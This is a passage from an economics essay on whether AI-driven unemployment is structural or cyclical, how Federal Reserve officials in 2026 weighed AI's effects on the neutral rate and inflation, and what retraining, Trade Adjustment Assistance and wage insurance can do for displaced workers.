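Sahin and colleagues concluded that mismatch between job seekers and vacancies explained at most a third of the 5.4-percentage-point rise in unemployment between 2006 and October 2009, and they kept that figure in the published version (2014). Mismatch between industries explained only 0.75 points of the rise, and mismatch between occupations a little over 1.5. Severe mismatch had seemed plausible because construction and manufacturing accounted for 54 percent of the payroll jobs lost in the recession. Location did not matter, contrary to a popular theory that falling house prices had stopped homeowners from moving to find work. Mismatch also declined during 2010, as it had after a smaller rise around the 2001 recession,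 so much of it was a product of the slump.

They regarded their estimates as an upper limit, because their calculation leaves out the costs of retraining and moving. For AI, though, the index could be too low, because it counts a beginning programmer and an advertisement for a senior one as a match if both belong to the same occupation. The monthly household survey includes too few unemployed people for them to divide occupations much more finely. They also found that mismatch between occupations in the Great Recession raised unemployment most among college graduates, a result closer to Cook's concern.

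### Kocherlakota changes his mind

By September 2012 Kocherlakota wanted easier policy than most of his colleagues did. *Planning for Liftoff* (Kocherlakota 2012) proposed keeping interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, provided that longer-run inflation expectations remained stable and the FOMC expected inflation of no more than 2.25 percent two years ahead.

He explained the change in an interview in the Minneapolis Fed's *Better Policy Through Better Communication* (2013). New research attributed only 1 to 1.5 percentage points of the rise in unemployment since 2007 to structural causes, and inflation in 2012 had been considerably lower than he expected. The outward shift of the Beveridge curve, on which he had based his 2010 argument, was still in the data, but he now interpreted it differently.

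His plan also let the FOMC keep rates low without first agreeing on how much unemployment was structural. Most FOMC estimates of the long-run unemployment rate lay between 5.2 and 6 percent, and he thought the slope of the Phillips curve was below 0.5. Even if the true long-run rate was 6 percent, unemployment of 5.5 percent would add at most 0.5 × (6 − 5.5), or 0.25 percentage points, to inflation. The FOMC could reconsider if the inflation forecast rose too far. In December 2012 it adopted similar thresholds of 6.5 percent for unemployment and 2.5 percent for inflation.

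Kocherlakota (2016), in *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors*, called his earlier concerns about mismatch "largely misplaced". He thought the error had done little harm because the rest of the FOMC had overruled him. In his view, the committee made a different mistake in 2009 and 2010, when its typical member expected unemployment to be about 7 percent and inflation still only 1.5 percent three years later, yet did not favor doing more.

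Unemployment eventually fell to 3.5 percent at the end of 2019, 3 points below the rate Kocherlakota's calculation had implied, while inflation stayed close to 2 percent or below it. One of his 2010 predictions did come true, since unemployment remained above 8 percent into 2012. But a long shortage of demand would have had the same result, so the correct forecast did not show which diagnosis was right.

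Some of the unemployment in 2010 may have been structural, even though it fell during the recovery. If Hall and Kudlyak are right that the natural rate fell alongside actual unemployment, the natural rate may have been high in 2010. Kocherlakota would then have been wrong mainly about how long the problem would last and whether a recovery could cure it.

### The opposite mistake in the 1970s

In the 1960s the president's Council of Economic Advisers treated unemployment of about 4 percent as full employment, and policymakers were slow to raise the figure. Later estimates put the natural rate in the 1970s nearer 6 percent. Many young people had entered the labor market, and young workers change jobs often. Productivity growth also slowed, so the economy could produce less than officials believed. Officials therefore greatly overestimated the slack in the economy when unemployment was between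 5 and 6 percent.

In *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* (2002), Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that policy in the 1970s was close to what a modern rule would have recommended, given the figures officials had at the time. On this account, officials responded sensibly to estimates that turned out to be badly wrong, rather than neglecting inflation. Other economists put more weight on oil prices, pressure from President Nixon, or a belief at the Federal Reserve that higher interest rates would do little to stop inflation. Consumer price inflation passed 14 percent in 1980. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates to almost 20 percent, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982.

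Cook warns against repeating this mistake, but the circumstances would be different with AI. In the 1970s, officials underestimated the natural rate of unemployment and overestimated productivity growth, and both errors made policy too loose. AI might raise both the natural rate and productivity. Missing the rise in the natural rate would lead officials to set interest rates too low, and missing the rise in productivity would lead them to set interest rates too high. Because these errors would at least partly offset each other, officials who missed both changes might come closer to the right policy than those who noticed only one.

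### What each error costs

Suppose weak demand causes 2 percentage points of unemployment, but officials attribute it to structural change for two years. During that time, 3.4 million people are out of work unnecessarily. If households and firms expect each year's inflation to match the last, the Phillips curve given earlier implies that inflation falls by 1.2 percentage points.

If policymakers make the opposite error and hold unemployment 2 points below the natural rate, inflation rises by 1.2 points, and lowering inflation again cancels out the gain in employment. The people who then lose their jobs may not be the same people who gained them.

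In the equation, the two errors have equal and opposite effects on inflation, but the harm they do depends on where inflation starts. In 2010 it was about 1 percent. A further fall of 1.2 points would have brought it to around zero, with interest rates already as low as the FOMC could readily set them. Treating slack as structural was the more dangerous error then, especially since long spells of unemployment can do lasting damage. Too much stimulus would at first only have brought inflation up to target, and the FOMC had plenty of room to raise rates.

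In August 2026 inflation was 3.4 percent, and adding 1.2 points would take it to 4.6 percent after more than five years above target. Too much stimulus would therefore do more harm than it would have in 2010. Kocherlakota's thresholds would not solve this problem, because their commitment to low rates applied only while the inflation forecast stayed near 2 percent.

Sweden offers a different precedent from the American recovery of the 2010s. Kocherlakota noted in 2012 that Swedish officials concluded, correctly in his view, that their country's banking and housing crisis of the early 1990s had permanently damaged its labor market. Officials who assumed that high unemployment is always cyclical would have been wrong there.

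### The readings in late 2026

Unemployment has fallen, so there is not yet a rise to explain, but the indicators can still help show whether the natural rate has gone up. In February Cook cited just under one vacancy per unemployed worker. The ratio is now about 1.1, based on 7.7 million openings in October, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026), and 6.9 million unemployed people in November.

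Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the openings rate rose from 4 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October. Over the same months, unemployment fell from 4.4 to 4.1 percent. This is a move up along the Beveridge curve, as expected when demand strengthens. The openings rate was last higher in May 2024, when unemployment was 4.0 percent, so the curve has hardly shifted during more than two years of rapid progress in AI.

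The new openings are also not mainly for jobs that AI cannot do. In October, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which Irwin counts among the fields most vulnerable to AI. One month's gains can reverse, and an opening does not always lead to a hire. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent, and the share of workers quitting slipped to 2.1 percent, which suggests that people are not confident of finding another job. Layoffs were only 1 percent of employment.

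Of the indicators, the length of unemployment looks worst. About 1.9 million people, or 28 percent of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks in November, the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *美国长期失业人口达190万人 占失业人口28%* (2026). That share is higher than the peak of the 1981–82 recession, although unemployment is much lower now. Structural unemployment would raise the share, but a low number of layoffs also raises it, even if nobody's search takes longer, because fewer people are newly unemployed. Another million people who had just lost their jobs would lower it to 24 percent. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), the economist Guy Berger argues that a closely related measure, the median length of unemployment, gives "a false signal".

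Bernanke checked in 2012 whether unemployment was falling only because people had given up looking for work, and the same doubt applies now that participation has dropped. Berger reports that 80.7 percent of people of prime working age, usually 25 to 54, had jobs in November, the same as in October. This measure excludes most retirees, but also the youngest workers, for whom the evidence of harm from AI is strongest.

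Slow wage growth is the best reason to think that the natural rate is still low. Average hourly earnings rose by 3 percent in the year to November. If AI had already raised the natural rate to 5.8 percent, unemployment of 4 percent would be almost 2 points below it, and employers should be bidding up pay. Productivity has lately grown by about 2.5 percent a year, so pay growth of 3 percent raises the labor cost of each unit of output by only about half a percent. Most of the inflation above 2 percent must come from something other than wages. Wage growth has picked up recently, to an annual rate of 3.65 percent over three months by Berger's calculation, but three months of data is weak evidence. Fear of AI may also be making workers reluctant to ask for more, which would lower the natural rate for as long as the fear lasted.

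## Whether AI calls for higher or lower interest rates

Even if officials knew exactly how much unemployment was structural, they would still need to estimate the neutral rate, which Cook also raised in Washington. She thought AI investment might have raised the neutral rate for now, but it could fall later, once productivity gains arrived or if AI made incomes more unequal.

Under the balanced-approach rule, the suggested policy rate rises 1 point for each point the neutral rate rises, and 2 points for each point the natural rate of unemployment rises. If AI raised both by 1 point, an official who followed the rule but missed both changes would set interest rates 3 points too low. If the neutral rate then fell to 1 point below its original level while the natural rate of unemployment stayed high, the same official would set rates only 1 point too low.

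### Saving, investment and the neutral rate

The neutral rate is the interest rate at which the amount people want to save equals the amount firms and households want to invest when the economy is at full employment. In *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, a speech given on February 6, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson (2026) used this relationship to argue that a persistent rise in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily. Firms would invest more because new equipment would earn more. Households that expected higher incomes would spend some of the money early and save less. With more borrowing and less saving, the interest rate that balances the two would have to rise.

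For a rough estimate, suppose that a 1-point rise in interest rates reduces investment by 0.75 percent of national income and increases saving by 0.25 percent. A gap of 1 percent of national income between saving and investment then moves the neutral rate by 1 point. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that workers save 10 cents of each extra dollar and owners save 60.

| Change | Gap it opens, as a share of national income | Effect on the neutral rate |
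|---|---|---|
| Firms invest an extra 1% of national income in data centers | 1% too little saving | +1 point |
| Households expecting higher incomes save less | 0.5% too little saving | +0.5 points |
| 2% of national income moves from workers to owners | 1% too much saving | −1 point |

Savings from abroad would shrink all three effects. The table also leaves out timing, which is central to Cook's argument. The effect in the first row lasts only while firms keep investing at the higher pace, but income that has moved from workers to owners adds to saving every year. So even if the neutral rate rises during the building boom, it could later fall below where it started.

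The effect of productivity gains on the neutral rate depends on whether people expect more of them. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, explained this in a May speech in Reykjavik, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), using a textbook model in which the neutral rate rises and falls with expected growth. Suppose AI makes the economy 3 percent more productive this year. If people expect it to add another percentage point to growth every year, they borrow against their future incomes and the neutral rate rises. If they expect part of the gain to fade, they save some of it and the neutral rate falls. If they expect the gain to last but no further gains, the neutral rate stays where it was before the boom.

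This is one way that realized gains could lower the neutral rate, as Cook suggested. People spend in anticipation of the gains, and once the gains arrive, there is less to anticipate. Cook and Jefferson therefore need not disagree, since he was describing faster growth that persists and she was also considering what happens afterward.

### Why her colleagues were wary of rate cuts

Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) noted in February that Jefferson and Barr could be at odds with the Trump administration and with Warsh, then its nominee for chairman, because of Jefferson's view of the neutral rate and Barr's doubt that the AI boom would justify rate cuts.

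Jefferson was more hopeful about inflation. He thought strong productivity growth might help bring it down, and expected progress to resume in 2026 as the effects of tariffs passed. But he also warned that AI investment could raise demand before it raised supply, which would push inflation up for a time unless the FOMC offset the extra demand. By November, he was saying that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He also said the timing and size of the productivity gains were still uncertain.

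Musalem compared AI to a "news shock", in which news about the future changes what people do today. Investors expect AI to be profitable, so they bid up share prices and finance data centers. Shareholders feel richer and spend more. This adds to demand now, while the extra supply from AI may be years away. Musalem wanted the FOMC to resist the extra demand and to cut rates later if higher productivity brought inflation down.

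His case is that cutting rates too early would do more harm than cutting too late. If the FOMC keeps rates high and the productivity gains arrive, it can cut then. If it cuts in advance and the gains don't arrive, inflation will be higher and the FOMC will have to convince the public that it will bring it down. This is persuasive while unemployment is low. But keeping rates too high for a year or two also puts people out of work, and if AI were displacing workers at the same time, many of them could have trouble finding new jobs.

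Musalem also considered the argument that low rates would speed up the productivity gains by making it cheaper to invest in new technology. He accepted that the cost of finance affects such investment, but thought relying on this took "a lot of faith". If investors stopped believing that inflation would return to target, they would demand higher interest on long-term loans, so low rates could end up making investment more expensive.

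Mary Daly's evidence from Silicon Valley, which is in the San Francisco Fed's district, weakens the argument further. According to *SF Fed president* (Brown and Irwin, 2026), she said that the "hyperscalers", the giant technology companies building most of the data centers, "aren't very interest rate-sensitive". If so, lower rates would do little to bring forward the benefits of their AI investment, and higher rates would do little to slow their building. Daly added that these companies might become more sensitive to rates as they borrowed more, and that many smaller investors in AI were already sensitive to them.

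Her observation also matters for the neutral rate, because if the largest investors ignore interest rates, other borrowers have to cut back instead. Suppose a 1-point rise in rates closes a gap of only 0.5 percent of national income instead of 1 percent. The same data centers then raise the neutral rate by 2 points, and most of the adjustment falls on homebuyers and ordinary businesses. Something like this may have happened in the first half of 2026, when business investment grew at a 10 percent annual rate while the level of housing investment fell about 3 percent, according to Cook (2026), in *Outlook for the US and Alaskan economies*.

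### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

People who want the Federal Reserve to be patient with an AI boom often cite Greenspan, who resisted calls to raise rates aggressively in the 1990s. Musalem pointed out that Greenspan's FOMC did not lower rates to accommodate the productivity boom either. It kept the policy rate above 5 percent while core consumer price inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from about 3 percent toward 2. It cut rates in 1998 because a financial crisis had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil and brought down the American hedge fund LTCM. Less than a year later it started raising rates again because the economy was overheating. At the time, Fed officials Larry Meyer and Al Broaddus stressed that faster productivity growth raises the real interest rate the economy needs.

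Greenspan could also wait more safely, because interest rates were already well above inflation. The table compares the 1990s with 2026, using the middle of the FOMC's target range and the latest inflation figure for each date.

| | Policy rate | Inflation | Policy rate after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s, before the 1998 cuts | Above 5% | 3% falling toward 2% (core CPI) | Above 3% |
| February 2026 | 3.6% | 2.9% (PCE, December) | 0.7% |
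| May 2026 | 3.6% | 3.8% (PCE, April) | −0.2% |
| August 2026 | 3.6% | 3.7% (PCE, June) | −0.1% |
| After the September 2026 rise | 3.9% | 3.4% (PCE, August) | 0.5% |

To get a rate of 3 percent after inflation in September, the FOMC would have had to set the policy rate at about 6.4 percent. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because economists generally think the neutral rate was higher in the 1990s, so a given rate held back spending less then than it would now. But inflation was falling under Greenspan, whereas it rose in the first half of 2026.

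Greenspan also had help that the FOMC lacks today. Musalem listed shrinking budget deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, expanding trade and migration, and an Asian recession that lowered commodity prices. He said these forces are now absent or reversed. The 1990s therefore support waiting to raise rates when inflation is falling and policy is already fairly tight, but they are a poor precedent for cutting rates in 2026.

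### AI's part in the inflation of 2026

PCE inflation rose from 2.9 percent in December 2025 to 3.8 percent in April 2026. In May, Cook said the main reason was gasoline, since the conflict in Iran had raised oil prices. Core inflation also rose, from 3 percent to 3.3 percent, its highest since 2023, so energy was not the only cause.

Tariffs had already pushed up the prices of goods in 2025. A tariff normally raises prices once and then stops adding to inflation. By July, Cook thought the increases from tariffs were mostly over, yet the prices of core goods, which had been falling before the pandemic, had been rising at a 5 percent annual pace since the start of the year. She attributed part of the new pressure to AI investment, which had raised the prices of chips, other high-tech equipment, software and utilities.

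AI's contribution to inflation is hard to estimate. Goods make up roughly a quarter of the core price index, so a 5 percent pace of goods inflation contributes about 1.25 points to core inflation. AI's contribution through goods must be well below that, since goods include cars, clothes and furniture, and tariffs and shipping costs explain some of the increase. Electricity and water prices had each risen by about 5 percent in a year. But electricity makes up only 1 or 2 percent of household spending, so a 5 percent increase directly adds no more than a tenth of a point.

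PCE inflation also covers only what households buy. If a server doubles in price, the index does not change until the shortage spreads to consumer goods or firms pass on their higher costs to households. Daly said some companies in her district were signing contracts to secure memory chips in advance, which is unusual because memory chips normally get cheaper quickly. Others were redesigning products to use fewer chips. She feared a repeat of the shortages after the pandemic, when carmakers lacked the chips to finish vehicles and car prices rose.

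### Expensive chips and expensive electricians

In September, Cook distinguished between price increases confined to AI industries and those that spread to the rest of the economy. The FOMC can do more about the second kind.

Suppose households spend 2 percent of their budgets on phones and computers, and a chip shortage raises those prices by 20 percent in a year. That adds 0.4 percentage points to inflation. If the prices stay at that level the next year, they add nothing to inflation, and if new chip factories bring them down, they reduce it. To offset the 0.4 points with interest rates, the FOMC would have to weaken demand for services such as haircuts and restaurant meals, whose prices had not caused the problem. That would probably put some waiters out of work without increasing the supply of chips.

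Data centers compete with other employers for electricians. If data-center developers offer higher pay, hospitals and homebuilders have to match it or wait, and they pass on some of the cost. Wages in the specialty construction trades had already risen notably by May. Higher interest rates are unlikely to make a technology giant delay a data center, but they can lead a housing developer to delay an apartment building. That frees electricians and slows the rise in their pay, though people who wanted the apartments have to wait longer.

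Cook expected the pressure on chip prices to ease as supply caught up, but Daly expected this to take longer than the one to three years that the Federal Reserve usually allows for such shocks to fade. Plans for data centers grew from more than $1.5 trillion in May to more than $2 trillion by the autumn, and companies have carried out only a small part of them. Not all of these plans will go ahead, but if most do, the demand for builders and electricity will last for years.

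By November, Cook was pointing to inflation in airfares, household appliances, furniture, hotels and restaurants, according to *美联储加息，又传新消息* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. Appliances contain chips, and airfares depend on the price of fuel. But furniture and restaurant meals depend little on chips or fuel, so the list is better evidence that inflation had become widespread than that AI had caused it.

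### Cook moves from waiting to raising rates

At Stanford in May, Cook supported keeping the policy rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. She expected tariffs and oil to push up prices only temporarily, and inflation to come down without a rate increase. But because inflation had risen, holding the rate steady still made borrowing cheaper in real terms. The policy rate after inflation was almost a percentage point lower than in February.

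In July, Cook compared her decisions to a seesaw, with the risk of job losses on one side and the risk of inflation on the other. It had tilted slightly toward jobs a year earlier but now tilted toward inflation, which was on course to be about a percentage point higher in 2026 than officials had expected. She was reassured that medium- and long-run inflation expectations were mostly steady, but added that this only showed that people trusted the Federal Reserve to act.

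In Anchorage on August 5, Cook gave three reasons why inflation might fall without a rate increase. The early effects of tariffs would drop out of the yearly figures, forecasters thought oil would get cheaper, and chip supply would begin to catch up with AI demand. But she did not think the FOMC could wait long, because inflation had been above target for five years.

Six weeks later she joined the unanimous vote to raise the policy rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent, the first increase in three years. Inflation had by then fallen slightly, to 3.4 percent in August, but Cook expected oil and AI demand to push it up again in the following months. She also thought the labor market could cope with higher rates, because unemployment had been falling.

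Cook said on September 28 that AI was, for now, delaying the return of inflation to 2 percent, Irwin reported. She expected AI's productivity gains to bring modest relief, but not for a few years. She also said that AI-driven rises in share prices were encouraging households to spend.

Central bankers have long tended to "look through" supply shocks such as an oil shortage, because higher interest rates cannot produce more oil but can destroy jobs. Saphir reported that Cook reconsidered this rule on October 1. Cook said that such shocks now came more often and had surprisingly persistent effects, so the best response might have changed.

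When Cook spoke in September, investors saw about a 70 percent chance of another rate increase in October. By October 19, they had turned to a possible increase in December, according to *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026). Most of the FOMC voted to leave rates unchanged in October, but Cook dissented and called for another quarter-point increase.

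She explained her vote at a central banking conference in Chile on November 20. Inflation had been above target for 67 months, and she saw no clear sign of it falling. Financial conditions were still loose, interest rates were not restraining AI investment, and share prices continued to support consumer spending. If the FOMC acted too late, it would have to raise rates more, doing more harm to households and the financial system. She said the Federal Reserve did not have the "luxury" of patience, as Arancibia (2026) reported in *Gobernadora de la Fed, Lisa Cook, destacó que Chile está en una*.

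The committee was more divided than the vote suggests. Some officials had favored an increase but would accept a pause if the FOMC signaled that more increases were coming, according to minutes of the October meeting reported by 证券时报. Warsh opposes giving such signals. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, had called inflation "disturbingly high" and blamed AI investment for part of it, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026).

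In her February warning, Cook doubted that rate cuts were the right treatment for AI unemployment, but in November she wanted rate increases partly because of AI inflation, although higher rates would barely affect the companies responsible. The two positions are consistent if the inflation has spread, because a tool too blunt for one industry or occupation can still slow a general rise in prices. Her case for the October increase therefore depends on the strength of her evidence that inflation had become general. Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) raised the related worry that higher rates might hold back the growth AI was bringing.

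### Has the neutral rate risen?

The economy's performance in 2026 fits the view that AI raised the neutral rate. In February, Jefferson judged that the policy rate was broadly within the range of estimates of the neutral rate. If the policy rate had stayed neutral, spending should have grown about as fast as the economy's capacity. Instead, output accelerated in the third quarter and unemployment fell, which suggests that interest rates were stimulating the economy.

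But that could have happened without a change in the neutral rate. Higher inflation had cut the inflation-adjusted policy rate from 0.7 percent to slightly below zero, which would also stimulate spending. If the neutral rate was 1 percent, as in the earlier examples, policy was already a little loose in February and became looser by May without any effect from AI. Both explanations support higher rates in 2026. However, the FOMC could return to its old settings once energy prices fell if oil was the main reason, whereas it would have to keep rates higher for as long as the boom lasted if AI investment had raised the neutral rate.

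An AI investment bust like the one Warsh described could quickly lower the neutral rate, perhaps by more than it had risen, especially if workers were by then receiving a smaller share of income.

### Where the productivity gains have gone

Officials described similar productivity figures differently. In July, Cook said that labor productivity was "booming", having grown by about 2.5 percent a year for two years. Jefferson had compared average growth of 2.2 percent since the start of 2020 with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. Musalem said only that productivity growth had recovered to near its average since the Second World War.

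Musalem's staff tried to judge whether the improvement would last. They assumed that productivity growth alternates between a fast regime and a slow one, and estimated which one the economy was in. In the first quarter of 2026, they put the probability of the fast regime at 25 percent. Growth was strong in mid-2025 but slowed to 1.6 percent in the fourth quarter and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The method is deliberately slow to recognize a change, because a few good quarters often don't last. It would probably have missed the start of the 1990s boom as well.

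Newer figures do not show productivity growth accelerating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI improved greatly in that time, but firms may need years to reorganize around it.

Productivity growth of 2.1 percent still holds down labor costs. With hourly pay rising by 3 percent, the labor cost of each unit of output rises by about 0.9 percent. At the 1.1 percent productivity growth of 2011–19, it would rise by 1.9 percent. Warsh argued earlier that firms would pass such savings on to customers, which would lower inflation. But prices have risen by more than 3 percent, so firms must have spent much of the saving on other costs, such as energy, tariffs and equipment, or kept it as profit.

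When prices rise faster than the labor cost of each unit, workers receive a smaller share of income. If firms' prices rise by 3 percent in a year and their unit labor costs by 0.9 percent, a labor share of 54 percent falls by about a percentage point. The actual share has been falling too. International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output, in the third quarter. The share could be below half for a full year in 2026, for the first time since records began in 1929. Barr's figure of 52.8 percent for the second quarter uses a different measure, but both measures are at or near record lows.

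According to the table of channels, a falling labor share should eventually reduce the neutral rate, because owners save more of their income than workers do. For now, owners are also getting richer from rising share prices and spending some of the gains. This may be why the inequality channel has had no visible effect on total spending, even though the shift in income from workers to owners is well under way.

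### How much room inflation leaves for cuts

With the policy rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, the FOMC has plenty of room to cut before reaching zero, but high inflation makes cuts harder to justify. Core inflation was 3.3 percent in June. The table applies the balanced-approach rule with a neutral rate of 1 percent. It holds the natural rate of unemployment at 4.3 percent except in the last column, where AI raises it along with actual unemployment.

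| Unemployment rate | Core inflation 2%, weak demand | Core inflation 3.3%, weak demand | Core inflation 3.3%, structural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 3.6% | 5.55% | 5.55% |
| 5.0% | 1.6% | 3.55% | 4.95% |
| 6.3% | Below zero | 0.95% | 4.95% |

With inflation at 2 percent, the rule would call for a cut from today's rate once unemployment passed 3.9 percent, but with inflation at 3.3 percent, unemployment would have to pass 4.8 percent. The difference is about 1.7 million unemployed people in a labor force of 170 million. The FOMC does not follow the rule strictly and has kept the policy rate well below the rule's rate, so officials might cut sooner. But they would still have to explain why they were adding to demand with inflation so far above target.

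In the last column, all the unemployment above 4.3 percent is structural, so the rule never calls for a cut. Cook warned about this situation in February. If AI had also raised the neutral rate by half a point, every figure in the table would be half a point higher.

Rate cuts might also do less for employment if inflation were high. The FOMC directly controls only an overnight rate, while rates on mortgages and many business loans depend on what investors expect over the coming years. If investors took a cut as a sign that the Federal Reserve had stopped trying to control inflation, long-term rates could rise, as Musalem warned, and firms and homebuyers would borrow less.

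An early rate increase could therefore help the people AI might displace later. If it brought inflation back to 2 percent before unemployment rose, the FOMC could then cut rates even if it was unsure why unemployment was rising, because a mistaken cut would do less damage. This argument supports Cook's October dissent and fits her February warning well. But higher rates could reduce hiring immediately, when young people already struggle to find work, and office jobs exposed to AI have been sensitive to rates before. Daly said the FOMC would not "lose track of the labor market", but those young workers are too few to have much effect on the national figures it watches.

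## Whether retraining and income support can do what rate cuts cannot

The FOMC cannot aim a rate cut at one group of workers, such as young programmers. In Washington, Cook suggested that education, workforce and other nonmonetary policies might be better suited to AI unemployment because they can work "in a more targeted way". She named no program and did not say who should pay. Bostic also looked to elected officials, jobless benefits and retraining, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Fed Chief’s Stark AI Warning* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of his Reuters interview. Barr called the record of such efforts "not encouraging", but he wanted society to start preparing while AI adoption was still early.

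A rate cut raises spending on things like houses, cars and restaurant meals, but it helps a displaced programmer only if some of that spending leads an employer to want to hire her. She may need income while she looks for work, a new skill, or an introduction to a firm that could use the skills she has, and a government can pay for any of these directly. If AI has put 340,000 young people out of work, the rough estimate given earlier, paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP, which is too little to affect inflation noticeably. In case B of the earlier example, AI leaves 2.5 million people structurally unemployed. Paying them the same amount would cost $75 billion a year, or about 0.25 percent of GDP.

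Income support would replace lost wages but would not put anyone back in a job. Programs meant to get people back to work have a more uneven record.

### Job counselors and training grants

The US Labor Department paid for a large randomized test of its two main job programs for adults. For Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) picked 28 local areas at random and assigned about 35,000 job seekers by lottery to one of three groups. The first group could use only basic services, such as a job center's resource room. The second could also get help from staff, including skills assessments and one-to-one advice. The third could get all of these services and apply for a training grant.

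Help from staff raised earnings. In surveys, people who could get it earned about $7,100, or 20 percent, more over 30 months than people limited to basic services. Government employment records, which leave out some kinds of work, showed a smaller gain of $3,300, or 7 percent, over 36 months. People who could get the help received an average of only 27 more minutes of one-to-one staff time than those limited to basic services.

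Access to training grants had no detectable effect on earnings over the 30 months, but this was a weak test of training itself. Half of the people who could apply for a grant enrolled in training, but so did 41 percent of those offered only staff help, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If training raised a trainee's earnings by 10 percent, average earnings in the two groups would differ by only about 0.9 percent, which the study could easily have missed. Trainees also gave up pay while they studied. Of the people with access to grants who trained for a specific occupation, only 41 percent found work in it.

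Unemployment was about 8 percent in 2012, when most participants entered the study, and funding for the programs was at its lowest in more than a decade. Fortson and colleagues note that the results might have been different in a stronger economy or with more funding. About 77 percent of participants had no education beyond high school, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. A laid-off programmer has different problems but might also benefit from a counselor who knows which local employers are hiring.

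### Training for particular industries

The training programs with the best results prepare people for jobs in a particular industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examines randomized evaluations of such programs for low-wage workers. The programs screen applicants, teach technical and workplace skills, and support trainees in other ways during the course. They raised earnings after training by 12 to 34 percent, largely by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations.

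One of these programs, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people with four training providers in Tulsa, New York City and northeast Ohio. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that the economic effects of sector programs can last more than two years and sometimes grow.

These gains may not carry over to everyone AI displaces. The programs chose whom to train. Someone in a low-wage job can also gain a lot by moving to a better-paid field, while a programmer who earned $150,000 may not find a course that restores her old pay.

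AI may also change the jobs people retrain for. Per Scholas, one of the two WorkAdvance providers in New York, trained people for entry-level computer support, work that AI can now partly do. A typical course in the federal study took about five months. At the recent pace of progress, the length of tasks AI can complete more than triples in that time. A course that teaches a narrow set of skills is therefore riskier than it was in 2012, and close contact with employers matters more.

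Firms can also retrain people before they lose their jobs. Barr cited a New York Fed survey in which some firms using AI had reduced their hiring plans or laid off a few people, but far more planned to retrain their staff. He also thought AI might make retraining easier by helping people learn. But retraining by employers doesn't help graduates whom those firms decide not to hire.

### Sixty years of helping workers displaced by imports

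The closest American precedent for a program to help workers displaced by AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose history Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. Congress created it in 1962 so that a minority of workers would not bear all the losses from lower tariffs. Workers had to petition the government to certify that they had lost their jobs because of imports. If it agreed, they could get extra income support and free training. For more than six years, the government approved none of the 26 petitions it received. After Congress loosened the rules, the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

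Economists disagree about whether the program helped participants. Leibenluft describes a 2012 evaluation by Mathematica that compared participants with unemployed people outside the program. After four years, participants had nearly matched the comparison group in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time spent in training. The evaluation put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, excluding any benefit from freer trade.

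Such a comparison can mislead if people who join a program had worse prospects to begin with. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by using differences between government investigators. Some approved petitions much more readily than others, and chance largely determined which one handled a case, so workers from similar factories could get different answers. Using 20 years of records, Hyman found that workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained but earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded only in states where training was short.

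Hyman's method better separates the program's effect from differences between workers. Participants in the Mathematica evaluation had to look for work during the Great Recession, which may also explain part of the disagreement.

Even if Hyman is right, the program reached too few people. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 of them started training. Congress let it lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers the government had already approved.

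Deciding who qualifies would be harder with AI than with import competition. When a factory closes, investigators have a list of its workers and can check whether imports of its product rose. But if an insurer shrinks its claims department by not replacing people who leave, there is no list of people who lost their jobs to AI, and the graduates it would otherwise have hired do not know that they missed out. When firms do lay people off, managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

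Leibenluft therefore favors better support for all workers who lose their jobs, whatever the cause, with extra help for any harm particular to AI. Otherwise, he points out, a well-paid office worker displaced by AI could get much more than a low-wage worker who lost a job for another reason. This complicates Cook's case for targeting, because a program that helps only people displaced by AI will miss many of them while it tries to establish why they lost their jobs.

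### Paying part of the lost wage

Wage insurance gives people money for taking a job that pays less than their old one. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could choose it instead of training. The government paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A clerk who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would get $5,000 a year.

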